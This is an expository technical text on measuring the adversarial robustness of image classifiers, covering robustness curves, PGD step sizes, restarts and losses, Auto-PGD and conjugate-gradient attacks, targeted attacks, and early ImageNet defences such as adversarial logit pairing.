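Evaluators can avoid choosing a budget by reporting robust accuracy at every budget. Let d(xᵢ) be the length of the smallest change that makes the classifier err on image i, with d(xᵢ) = 0 if it errs without any change. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images with d(xᵢ) > ε.

Suppose the smallest perturbations that make classifier A misclassify four images have sizes 1, 2, 6 and 9, in units of 1/255, and those for classifier B have sizes 3, 3, 5 and 5. If the attacker is allowed perturbations of up to 2/255, A is right on half the images and B on all of them. At 4/255 both are right on half, so a leaderboard that used only this limit would rank them equally. At 5.5/255, A is still right on half and B on none.

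Attacks can only estimate these distances from above, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest successful change, so one run per image is enough to plot the whole curve. PGD works at a fixed budget, so it must be rerun for each new one. Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search on each image to save computation. Dong and colleagues did this, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an earlier version of their paper, reports 20 steps at every budget tried, usually with a step size of 0.15ε. They used the basic iterative method, which they considered close enough to PGD to substitute for it. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) builds its curves in the same way.

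Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of defences could change with the perturbation budget and the number of attack iterations. In their clearest example, on CIFAR-10, TRADES beat standard adversarial training at a budget of 0.05 but lost to it at 0.15. Those budgets are about 13/255 and 38/255, well above the usual 8/255, so this reversal may not matter much in practice. On ImageNet, feature denoising did best under white-box attack. Without an attack, though, it scored 64.3% against 78.0% for an undefended Inception v3, so the ranking of those two models must reverse at some small budget.

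True robust accuracy depends on the size of the perturbation allowed, but not on how many steps the attack takes. So if more steps change the ranking of the defences, at least one of the earlier accuracy figures was too high.

### Ranking without a fixed budget

Scionis and colleagues ranked their models at ten budgets. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. Some of this movement reflects small differences, since only nine images out of 1,000 separate the top three models at 4/255, but there are also real reversals. For example, I3 leads I1 by almost nine points at 4/255, but I1 overtakes it at larger budgets. This is the only ℓ∞ reversal beyond 4/255 that they report.

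Their alternative is to rank models by the area under the curve, which equals the average of the smallest distances. In the example above, the area is 4.5 for A and 4 for B, so A ranks higher.

To turn areas into scores, Scionis and colleagues imagine a composite defence that has, on each image, the largest distance achieved by any model in the pool. They divide each model's area by the composite's and call the result the Defense Optimality Index. For A and B, the composite's distances are 3, 3, 6 and 9, which average 5.25, so the scores are 0.86 and 0.76. Adding a poor classifier C, with distances of 8, 1, 1 and 1, raises the composite's average to 6.5 because of one image. The scores of A and B then fall to 0.69 and 0.62, although neither model has changed. Their order stays the same because both areas are divided by the same number. The researchers have released a fixed reference pool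 so that scores remain comparable.

On ImageNet, ranking by area instead of at 4/255 moves I3 from first place to fourth, behind I9, I10 and I4, and puts I1 ahead of I2. The curves for each pair that changes order must therefore cross.

Using the area avoids picking one budget, but it is still a choice about which budgets matter, because it gives equal weight to every equal interval of ε, including intervals where the change is plainly visible. A defence can have a high average because a few images resist very large changes, even if it fails on many others at 1/255. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show this, and advise practitioners to consider where on the curve they need robustness.

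### One budget or a whole curve?

The reasons for fixing the budget are mostly practical. Groups can compare their results only if they used the same threat model, and with a shared budget, later attackers have a definite claim to test. *RobustBench* (2020) describes a public leaderboard with fixed budgets and separate rankings for ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Testing at ten budgets with PGD takes about ten times as much compute as testing at one, which is a serious burden on ImageNet. Adversarial training also targets a particular budget, and it is reasonable to test a defence on what its designers set out to do.

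The weakness of a standard budget is that designers can tune their defences to that test alone. In the ℓ∞ column, I1 looks as good as I2. Minimum-norm attacks have also weakened the argument that plotting accuracy against perturbation size takes too much compute, since they produce the curve without repeated runs. For most papers, it is sensible to report results at the standard budget for comparison and print the curve beside them, preferably with a second norm.

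### Do real attackers respect a norm?

A common objection is that norm budgets describe real attackers poorly. Someone trying to get a forbidden image past a filter can crop it, rotate it or cover part of it, and has no reason to keep the change to each pixel small. Norm budgets are also a poor measure of visual similarity. Cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it can change pixel values near a sharp edge by far more than 8/255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 would usually rule out this harmless edit. By LPIPS, however, the edit alters the image about as much as an attack at 8/255 does.

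Carlini and colleagues give the usual reply, that a norm budget is a minimal test, so a low score is informative even if no real attacker works within such a budget. A high score is much weaker evidence because it covers only changes inside the budget. The reply also depends on every allowed change leaving the image's correct label the same. That is a fair assumption at 4/255, but the experiments with human viewers make it doubtful at 16/255.

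## How do step size, iterations and restarts change the result?

Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD searches a box around the original image. The step size α and the number of steps n determine how much of that box a single run can cover, and the number of restarts r sets the number of runs. A bad choice of any one of these can waste the computation spent on the others.

### Can the attack cross the box?

No pixel value can travel further than nα in one run. With ε = 16, α = 2 and n = 10, in colour levels, that is 20 levels. From the clean image this is enough, since both ends of the range are 16 levels away. After a random start, however, a value may have to cross its whole range of 32 levels. Under a uniform random start, the distance to the end that the gradient favours is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 32. It exceeds 20 for 12/32 of the pixel values, or 37.5%, and these can't get there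 even if their gradients keep the same sign throughout. Whenever nα is less than 2ε, the share that falls short is

1 − nα/(2ε)

The shortfall matters because the best change under an ℓ∞ budget tends to push most values to the ends of their ranges. If the loss were exactly linear, this ten-step attack would on average raise it only 86% as much as a single full-sized step from the clean image would. Restarts don't help, because about 37.5% of the values fall short again on every run.

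Sixteen steps of size 2 would be just enough to cross the box, but only if no gradient changed sign along the way, so it is safer to allow several crossings. Croce and Hein used 100 steps when they compared attack settings, and even their smallest step size, ε/10, was enough for each value to cross its range five times.

### Steps that are too large

A large step, by contrast, can overshoot. With α = 2ε, every step moves each pixel value to one end of its range, unless its gradient is zero, so the attack tests only the corners of the box of allowed perturbations. With α = ε, a value that has reached one end can then be only at an end or at its original level. If the loss peaks between these levels, the search jumps back and forth over the peak.

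Croce and Hein attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50 on 1,000 images, using a perturbation budget ε of 4/255 and five restarts. They measured robust accuracy of 31.5% with a step size of ε/10, 31.4% with ε/4 and 34.0% with 2ε. The two smaller steps gave nearly the same result, but the 2ε attack fooled the model on 26 fewer images than the ε/4 attack.

For some defences, though, the largest step works best. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with feature scattering, the same three step sizes gave robust accuracies of 67.4%, 66.8% and 57.3%. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss surface, which makes following the local gradient closely a poor strategy. They think PGD with huge steps does better because it acts as an informed random search. If a very large step gives a much lower robust accuracy than a moderate one, there may therefore be a problem with the defence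 as well as the attack.

A step size that works well on average can also work poorly on a new defence. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compares six step sizes from ε/75 to ε on several models and budgets. The best on average were ε/10 under ℓ∞ and ε/4 under ℓ2. The paper also tests a CIFAR-10 defence whose logits were so large that the gradient had vanished, dividing the logits by a million before the attack to restore it. On that defence, ε/10 left 12.9% of images correctly classified, while ε/2 left 2.5%.

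### Reading a convergence plot

Evaluators can check many of these choices by plotting the loss against the step number. If the curve is still climbing at the last step, the attack stopped too early. If it zigzags, the step is probably too large. The plot should show the current loss rather than the best loss so far, which never falls and so hides the zigzags. Plotting robust accuracy also helps, because the average loss can look flat while a few images are still close to being misclassified.

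A flat loss curve doesn't prove that the attack has found the highest loss. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Except with extremely small steps, the loss levelled off after a few iterations. The level varied with the step size and was always below the loss that a better step-size schedule reached. An attack with 1,000 steps may have stopped making progress long before the end, so Croce and Hein call the number of iterations a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

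### What restarts add and what they cost

Restarts help when only some of the local maxima inside the box are high enough to cause an error. Suppose that a run from a random point fools the classifier on a given image with probability q. The chance that at least one of r runs succeeds is then

1 − (1 − q)ʳ

Let q be the probability that a single run from a random start succeeds on a given image, independently of other runs. If q = 0.5, five runs have a 97% chance of at least one success. If q = 0.001, twenty runs have a 2% chance, and about 700 are needed for a 50% chance. Robust accuracy therefore tends to fall quickly over the first few restarts and then very slowly, as later restarts succeed on images with low q. If q is zero, more restarts make no difference.

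An attack with r runs of n steps needs n × r forward and backward passes per image, so ten runs of 100 steps take as much compute as one run of 1,000. An evaluator can save much of this compute by dropping each image as soon as the attack succeeds on it. If the first of ten runs fails on 45% of images, the other nine together take at most about as much compute as four full runs.

Running the attack still takes considerable time. Croce and Hein reported that PGD took 4,738 seconds on 50 images from Restricted ImageNet, a version of the dataset with fewer and broader classes. That time covered five budgets, with 150 steps and ten restarts at each. At that rate, one budget on 50,000 images would take about 11 days.

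### Tuning the attack on CIFAR-10

Most systematic tuning of PGD has used CIFAR-10, where attacks take less computation. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tuned PGD against their own defence, which added 500,000 unlabelled images to adversarial training. Each attack used five restarts and a perturbation budget of 8/255, or about 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The table gives robust accuracy.

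| Steps | α = 0.005 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63.4% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| 40 | 62.8% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| 60 | 62.6% | 62.5% | 62.8% |

All nine settings let the attack cross the full range of allowed perturbations, and the resulting accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. More iterations strengthened the attack most at the smallest step size. Carmon and colleagues then used 40 steps of size 0.01 and varied the number of restarts. Increasing the restarts from 2 to 20 lowered accuracy from 62.7% to 62.3% and took ten times the computation.

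Croce and Hein tested the same network with AutoAttack, which includes other losses and other kinds of search, and measured a robust accuracy of 59.5%, compared with the roughly 62% one would estimate from these numbers alone. Tuning had brought this form of PGD close to its best possible result, but other attacks could lower the accuracy further.

More restarts can have a larger effect than Carmon's experiment suggests. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on shrunken ImageNet images and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. It scored 57.4% against a 20-step attack and 57.2% against a 100-step attack. Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, then combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and lowered the score to 52.9%.

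That last attack took 100,000 forward and 100,000 backward passes per image, so Mosbach ran it on only 1,000 test images. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so restarts may not account for the whole drop. AutoAttack later gave 54.9% on all 10,000 test images. Even so, the test with 100 steps and no restarts had clearly overstated the network's robustness, although the attack seemed to have converged because the result barely changed between 20 and 100 steps.

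Restarts can also miss the same images repeatedly. On another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, Croce and Hein found that PGD left 30.5% accuracy after one run, 30.0% after ten and 29.6% after 100. A single run of their boundary attack, which moves towards the nearest point where the predicted class changes, left 23.8%, so PGD's weakness here was not due to its starting points.

### Two thousand steps on ImageNet

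Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) ran the longest of these attacks on ImageNet in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They observed that a small change to the pixels produces strong, noisy activity in a network's intermediate layers, in parts of the picture with no relevant content. Their defence adds blocks that smooth these layers. In the best version, each block replaces the values at each position with a weighted average over all positions, giving more weight to similar ones. The block then applies a 1×1 convolution, which recombines the values at each position separately, and adds the result to the block's original input.

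The denoising blocks work alongside adversarial training. Xie and colleagues trained their networks against 30 steps of PGD with ε = 16 and α = 1. They started the attack from a random point in 80% of the training batches and from the clean image in the rest. Training a ResNet-152 took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs, even without the blocks.

For testing, they attacked all 50,000 validation images at ε = 16, with a random start and a randomly chosen target class for each image. They counted any wrong label as an error, even if it was not the target class. The step size was 1, except in the ten-step attack, where it was 1.6. The fourth network in the table, a variant that won a 2018 defence competition, has a different base network and denoising blocks throughout.

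| Network | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, adversarial training only | 52.5% | – | 39.2% |
| With four denoising blocks | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| Same blocks without the 1×1 convolution | 52.1% | 36.8% | – |
| Competition winner | 56.0% | 40.4% | – |

The main denoising network's accuracy fell by 10.2 points when the attack went from ten steps to 100, and by another 2.9 points from 100 to 2,000. Xie and colleagues saw little further drop between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Some of the first drop probably comes from the ten-step attack's limited reach. Ten steps of 1.6 cover only 16 levels, so half the pixel values could not reach the end of their allowed range that the gradient pointed towards. A hundred steps of 1 can cross the whole range three times.

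Ten steps were also too few to rank two of the defences correctly. The competition winner was 0.3 points ahead of the main denoising network at ten steps but 5.1 points behind at 100. Removing the 1×1 convolution appeared to lower accuracy by only 3.6 points in the ten-step test, but the drop was 8.7 points at 100 steps. The benefit of the denoising blocks over plain adversarial training changed less, from 3.2 points after ten steps to 3.4 after 2,000.

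The 2,000-step attack needed little computation compared with training, so limited computing power was not a good reason to stop at ten steps. Running it on the full validation set took 100 million forward passes and the same number of backward passes. Training for 110 epochs on 1.28 million images with a 30-step attack takes about 4.2 billion of each, so the long evaluation added around 2% to the computation used for training.

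The plateau near 42.6% applies only to attacks with random targets. Qin and colleagues' untargeted attack reduced a feature-denoising network's accuracy to 7.5% with the same budget.

### Choosing the step size automatically

Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD, sets the step size automatically. It starts with large steps to explore the allowed perturbations and shortens them when progress slows. The user sets only the total number of steps, N.

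1. Start with a step size of 2ε, and take one ordinary PGD step.
2. For every later step, first compute the point z that an ordinary PGD step would reach from the current point xₖ. Then combine that move with the previous one, and project the result back into the box: xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).
3. Save the new point if its loss is the highest so far.
4. At certain checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there.
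5. After each halving, go back to the best point found so far and continue from there.

The second term in step 2 is momentum, which damps oscillation. If a pixel value has just moved up by 4 and the gradient step alone would now move it down by 4, it moves down by only 2.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps, and each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, with a minimum of 6%. For N = 100, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step size stays at 2ε after the first checkpoint only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raised the loss. If the attack halves the step size at every checkpoint, the final step size is ε/128.

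Because the schedule depends on the total number of steps, a longer run also explores for longer. Its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. The first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run are therefore weaker than an attack designed for 100 steps, so an evaluator can't infer the shorter attack's result from the longer run.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step attacks, which used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models, though the average gain was modest. The strongest fixed setting overall, momentum with a step of ε/4, reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00%. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the best fixed setting reduced robust accuracy to 31.4% and Auto-PGD to 30.9%, a difference of five images.

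Auto-PGD's main advantage is that it does about as well as a carefully tuned attack without any tuning, but it isn't always the strongest choice. On the feature-scattering network, it left accuracy at 62.0%, almost five points higher than plain PGD did with a fixed step of 2ε.

### Conjugate gradient attacks

Later work has kept Auto-PGD's idea of a shrinking step and changed the direction. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* introduced Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), which combines the current gradient gₖ with the previous search direction sₖ₋₁:

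sₖ = gₖ + βₖsₖ₋₁

βₖ = gₖ·(gₖ − gₖ₋₁) / (sₖ₋₁·(gₖ₋₁ − gₖ))

Each pixel value then moves by the step size in the direction given by the sign of sₖ. Conjugate gradient methods normally search along each direction for the best step length, but that would require extra forward passes, so ACG uses Auto-PGD's checkpoints and step-size halving rule instead. Its points move further at each step than Auto-PGD's, and the wrong class with the highest logit changes more often. A single run can therefore try several ways of causing a misclassification, whereas PGD would normally need restarts to do so.

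The weight βₖ can become very large when the change in the gradient is almost perpendicular to the last direction, because its denominator is then close to zero. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, found that its average size reached about 500 at some iterations. The old direction then far outweighs the new gradient, and the search keeps going the same way. When βₖ is too large, their version, ReACG, recomputes it from gradients scaled to length one and uses the new value if it is smaller. They also retuned the checkpoints using five CIFAR-10 networks. This moved the first checkpoint from 22% to 43% of the run, so the attack keeps its largest step for almost twice as long.

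Yamamura and colleagues tested the three attacks on ten robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench, with a budget of 4/255 and 5,000 images. With a loss based on the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one, ReACG was the strongest attack on all ten. Robust accuracy was 0.46 to 0.96 points lower than under Auto-PGD, and 0.77 points lower on average. Most of that gain came from ACG itself, and the 2024 changes added 0.2 points. ReACG was weaker than Auto-PGD on one CIFAR-10 defence that combines two networks, where robust accuracy was 70.1% under ReACG and 69.4% under Auto-PGD.

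Replacing Auto-PGD with ReACG, the better optimiser, slightly lowered the scores of all ten ImageNet networks but did not change which defence looked best. Their ranking stayed the same, except that two networks 0.02 points apart became tied.

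## Which loss and which target label should the attack use?

The choice of loss and target label can matter more on ImageNet than the number of steps. Xie and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-152 classified 39.2% of images correctly under a 2,000-step attack towards random target labels, but only 6.3% under Qin and colleagues' untargeted attack, which used 200-step runs with 20 restarts.

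### Why ImageNet tests were often targeted

Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar, so an untargeted attack may only change a label from German shepherd to Doberman. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argued that such an error may not mean much. So when they attacked ImageNet defences, they picked a random wrong class for each image and reported how often the attack made the classifier predict that class.

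Some evidence supports the worry about dog breeds. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) found that when untargeted adversarial examples made on one network were tried on another, a large number of the errors were plausible confusions between similar classes. The study covers transferred attacks, so the share of such errors may be different when the attacker has the model's own gradients.

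But the argument for targeted attacks applies to people trying to break a defence, because a harder attack is more convincing when it succeeds. Defenders face a harder test from untargeted attacks, as Athalye and colleagues wrote in the same passage. Kannan and colleagues cited only that passage's preference for targeted attacks to explain why all their ImageNet accuracies came from such attacks. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the recommendation does not extend to showing that a defence is secure, so they called robustness to targeted attacks alone a weaker claim.

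It seems right to count an attack as successful even when it only changes the prediction to a similar class. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy counts a German shepherd labelled "Doberman" as an error, and a robust accuracy that left out the same mistake would not be comparable with it. An evaluator who cares about the difference can separately report how many errors stay within a group of similar classes.

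### Random, least-likely and runner-up targets

Targeted attacks also differ a lot in how they choose the target class. A random target is drawn uniformly from the wrong classes. The least-likely target is the class the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image, and the runner-up is the wrong class with the highest logit. For a photograph of a terrier, the runner-up is probably another terrier, and the least likely class might be a type of boat.

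Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured how much the choice of target matters on an undefended Inception v3. They searched for the smallest successful change to each of 1,000 ImageNet images. The average ℓ2 norm of these changes was 0.32 for an untargeted attack, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the least likely class. Requiring a random target therefore made the attack harder by about as much as cutting its ℓ2 budget to a third.

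Choosing a hard target label lowers the success rate of weak attacks the most. The fast gradient sign method fooled the same network on every image when any wrong label counted as success. It reached a random target on only 2% of images and the least likely class on none, even though Carlini and Wagner used whatever step size worked best.

### One run, two figures

Suppose an evaluator attacks 100 images, each with a random target label. Afterwards the classifier labels 30 correctly, gives 25 the target label and gives the other 45 different wrong labels. Robust accuracy under this attack is 30% and the attack success rate is 25%. If the evaluator subtracts the success rate from 100% and reports 75% robustness, the 45 images with other wrong labels are counted as successful defences.

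The 30% is an upper bound on robustness to untargeted attacks, since every wrong label was counted as an error. The bound may be very loose, because the attack was optimised to produce a specific wrong label rather than any wrong label.

The same gap appears in real figures. On the adversarially trained ResNet-152, Qin and colleagues measured a 40.0% success rate for random targets at 16/255. Xie and colleagues reported 39.2% accuracy, so about a fifth of images were neither classified correctly nor given the target label. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different runs. Many of those images were probably misclassified before the attack.

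A low targeted success rate also doesn't mean that a network is almost perfectly robust. Qin and colleagues measured a 0.5% success rate at 4/255 on a network whose accuracy under untargeted attacks was only 39.7%.

When a targeted attack works almost every time, the network's accuracy is close to 100% minus the attack's success rate. Engstrom and colleagues attacked an adversarial logit pairing network with random targets and found 0.6% accuracy and a 98.6% success rate, so the network assigned fewer than one image in 100 to a class that was neither the correct class nor the target. Their untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

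### How cross-entropy fails

Most PGD implementations maximise the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

A step along this gradient lowers the correct class's logit and raises each wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's probability. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, 1 − p_y and the probabilities of the wrong classes are all close to zero, so the whole gradient is too.

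Suppose a three-class network outputs logits (40, 0, 0), where the first class is correct. Each wrong class has a probability of about e⁻⁴⁰, or 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸. The weights on the three logit gradients are therefore −8.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸. In exact arithmetic, such small weights would not harm an ℓ∞ attack, because it uses only the sign of each gradient component.

However, computers round these values. The smallest positive number in standard 16-bit arithmetic is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so all three weights become zero and the attack leaves the image unchanged. In the more usual 32-bit arithmetic, the first probability rounds to exactly 1 and its weight becomes zero, but the other two weights stay nonzero. The correct logit then has no effect on the gradient, and the attack can change pixels in the wrong direction. Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers the first logit by 3 and the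 second by 1, and leaves the third unchanged. This brings both wrong classes closer to the correct one, so the attack should brighten the pixel. The exact gradient is (6 − 1) × 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is positive, but rounding removes the 6 and leaves only the −1, so the attack darkens the pixel. Once the gap between the logits passes about 100, the remaining weights round to zero as well.

Dividing the logits by 10 gives (4, 0, 0). The model still predicts the first class, but the probability is now 0.965 and the weights are −0.035, 0.018 and 0.018, which any computer can handle. Rescaling never changes which class has the highest logit, so it doesn't affect true robust accuracy, though it can greatly change the measured value.

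Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 defence with 81.3% accuracy without attack. Nearly every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and PGD with that loss reduced accuracy only to 78.9% at all three step sizes they tried. With a loss that compares logits directly, the same attack reduced accuracy to about 40%. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the cross-entropy also gave a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

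An earlier defence, defensive distillation, seemed to work because of the same problem. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, such as 100, and removes the division at test time, so the logits are roughly 100 times larger. In Carlini and Wagner's experiment, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. Distillation had seemed to cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%, but attacks on the logits succeeded on every image. Dividing the logits by 100 again should make some of the older attacks work, but it did not help the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why, so an evaluator should not rely on rescaling alone.

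The problem can also occur in networks without inflated logits. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) ran Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack on a small, undefended CIFAR-10 network. The attack succeeded on all images with a loss on the logits and on 88.6% with a loss on the softmax outputs, although it has no fixed norm budget.

### Losses that compare logits

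The margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, leaves out the softmax:

M(x, y) = max zᵢ − z_y, with the maximum over the wrong classes i

The gradient of the margin loss is the gradient of the highest wrong logit minus that of the correct logit. The weights on these two gradients are always 1 and −1, so they don't vanish when the network is confident. If the first class is correct, logits of (40, 0, 0) give a loss of −40. The loss becomes positive exactly when the classifier makes an error, whereas no single cross-entropy value separates correct classifications from errors. For a targeted attack, the evaluator can replace the highest wrong logit with the target's logit or, as Carlini and Wagner did, minimise the highest other logit minus the target's logit.

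The margin loss still grows and shrinks with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle cause numerical trouble here too. Croce and Hein remove this dependence with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum again over the wrong classes

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of (40, 10, 0), the DLR loss is −30/40, or −0.75. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes the margin loss from −30 to −3,000 but doesn't change the DLR loss or its gradient with respect to the image.

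Because the DLR loss is a ratio, at logits of (40, 0, 0) it equals −1, its lowest possible value, and a small change to the first logit doesn't alter it. The attack has to separate the two wrong logits before the gradient pushes the correct one down. This may be part of why no single loss works best in every case.

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Under Auto-PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. Individual results can differ far more. On one CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy was 85.6% with cross-entropy but below 1% with each of the other losses. The margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better, so DLR is the safer of the two. Cross-entropy remains useful against randomised defences because it keeps lowering the network's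 confidence in the correct class after the first misclassification.

On ImageNet, their results for two adversarially trained ResNet-50s, one trained for ℓ∞ and the other for ℓ2, look quite different. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 images.

| Attack | ℓ∞ network, 4/255 | ℓ2 network, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 31.4% | 31.6% |
| PGD, margin | 31.6% | 30.7% |
| PGD, DLR | 32.1% | 30.9% |
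| Auto-PGD, DLR, untargeted | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR, nine targets in turn | 27.7% | 28.3% |

Switching between untargeted losses changed the result by less than a point. Targeting nine wrong classes in turn lowered it by 4.3 points on the first network and 2.6 on the second. The targeted attack used nine runs, compared with five for the untargeted attack, but extra restarts rarely lower the result that much on adversarially trained networks.

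*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also concluded that no loss is reliable enough on its own. The margin loss was the most dependable on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Switching between cross-entropy and the margin loss within one run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and switching between cross-entropy and DLR lowered it by a further 1.39.

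### Trying several targets in turn

A targeted attack can beat an untargeted one even when any error counts as success, because an untargeted attack can be drawn early towards a class that it cannot reach within the budget. Suppose the logits of two wrong classes, A and B, are both 3 below the correct logit on the clean image. Brightening the image by the whole budget leaves A 1 below and B 7 below. Darkening it by the whole budget puts B 1 above and leaves A 5 below. Only B can cause an error, but if the random start is brighter than the original, A has the highest wrong logit, so the margin loss leads the attack to brighten the image further, and it stops with A still 1 below. Half the starts fail in this way, so at least one of two runs succeeds with a probability of 75%. An attack that targets A in one run and B in the next always succeeds in this example.

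*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar example to motivate the MultiTargeted attack. The attack runs once for each wrong class t, maximising z_t − z_y, and succeeds if any run produces any wrong label. If the network is linear over the allowed changes and those changes form a convex set, these runs are guaranteed to find the best attack. In a million simulations with random three-class linear classifiers, ordinary PGD with two restarts found 96.2% of the possible errors. When only one wrong class was within reach, it found 92.4%. Good classifiers tend to have few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD is weakest on these classifiers, which most need careful testing.

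The guarantee does not carry over to deep networks, because they are not linear. On an MNIST network with a very uneven loss surface, Gowal and colleagues found that ordinary PGD did slightly better than the multi-targeted attack for the same amount of computation. Adversarially trained networks for larger images behave more nearly linearly around each image, and the multi-targeted attack usually does better on them.

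The choice of target label can also change the ranking of defences. In one of Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparisons, adversarial training was 0.3 points ahead of their own method under an untargeted attack but 3.0 points behind under a multi-targeted one. Both attacks used differences between logits, so most of the reversal comes from the change of target.

The computation needed to target every wrong class grows with the number of classes. At 200 steps and 20 restarts for each of 999 wrong classes, one ImageNet image needs about four million forward passes and as many backward passes. Qin and colleagues left the attack out of their ImageNet results because it could take several days even on 50 GPUs, though they were testing only 1,000 images.

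Gowal and colleagues reduce the computation by targeting only the wrong classes with the highest logits. With as few as two target classes, their multi-targeted attack beat ordinary PGD given the same amount of computation on all three ImageNet networks they tested at 16/255. AutoAttack also targets only the top wrong classes, using nine targets and 100 steps for each, or 900 steps per image.

Two of those three networks were Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152s, one with denoising blocks and one without. The denoising network did better against ordinary untargeted PGD, as it had against Xie and colleagues' random-target attacks, but the two did equally well against the multi-targeted attack. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoising blocks leave fewer wrong classes that an attack can reach, which makes ordinary PGD more likely to miss them.

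## What did logit pairing claim to achieve on ImageNet?

Kannan and colleagues proposed adversarial logit pairing in March 2018. They reported that every earlier ImageNet defence had about 1% accuracy under strong multi-step white-box attacks, while their method kept 27.9% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

### ImageNet defences before 2018

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio brought adversarial training to ImageNet. They trained an Inception v3 on batches of 32 images and replaced half of each batch with adversarial versions. They made these by taking a single gradient step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

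Kurakin and colleagues chose not to use the fast gradient sign method, which steps away from the correct label, because of a problem they called label leaking. A network trained on examples made with this method was 87.0% accurate on them at a budget of 16/255 but only 76.6% accurate on clean images. A single step computed from the correct label leaves a simple pattern in the pixels, and the network had apparently learned to identify the label from that pattern.

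Adversarial training with least-likely targets helped greatly against a one-step attack but barely helped against a 20-step one. Under the one-step attack at 16/255, the trained network was 73.9% accurate, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. Under 20 steps of one colour level each, again towards the least likely class, the trained network was 1.5% accurate and the ordinary one 0.7%. Training on multi-step examples did not help either, and the researchers suspected that robustness to multi-step attacks might need much larger networks.

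Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained the gap between the two results. A network can reduce its loss on one-step adversarial examples either by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface sharply around each image, so that a single gradient step goes in a poor direction. To test for this gradient masking, they used half the budget for a random step and the other half for a gradient step from the new point. Accuracy on the network from the 2016 paper fell from 73.4% to 35.2%. This attack even beat one that took two gradient steps, so the gradient at the clean image was less useful than a random direction.

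As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues generated some of the adversarial training images on other, fixed networks. The network being trained cannot weaken those images by changing its own loss surface. They tested the result with 20 black-box attacks, which used adversarial images made on networks that had played no part in the training. Accuracy under the most damaging attack was 66.6%, compared with 59.2% for ordinary one-step adversarial training. A larger network trained in the same way came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition for ImageNet defences. Multi-step white-box attacks still worked about as well as before.

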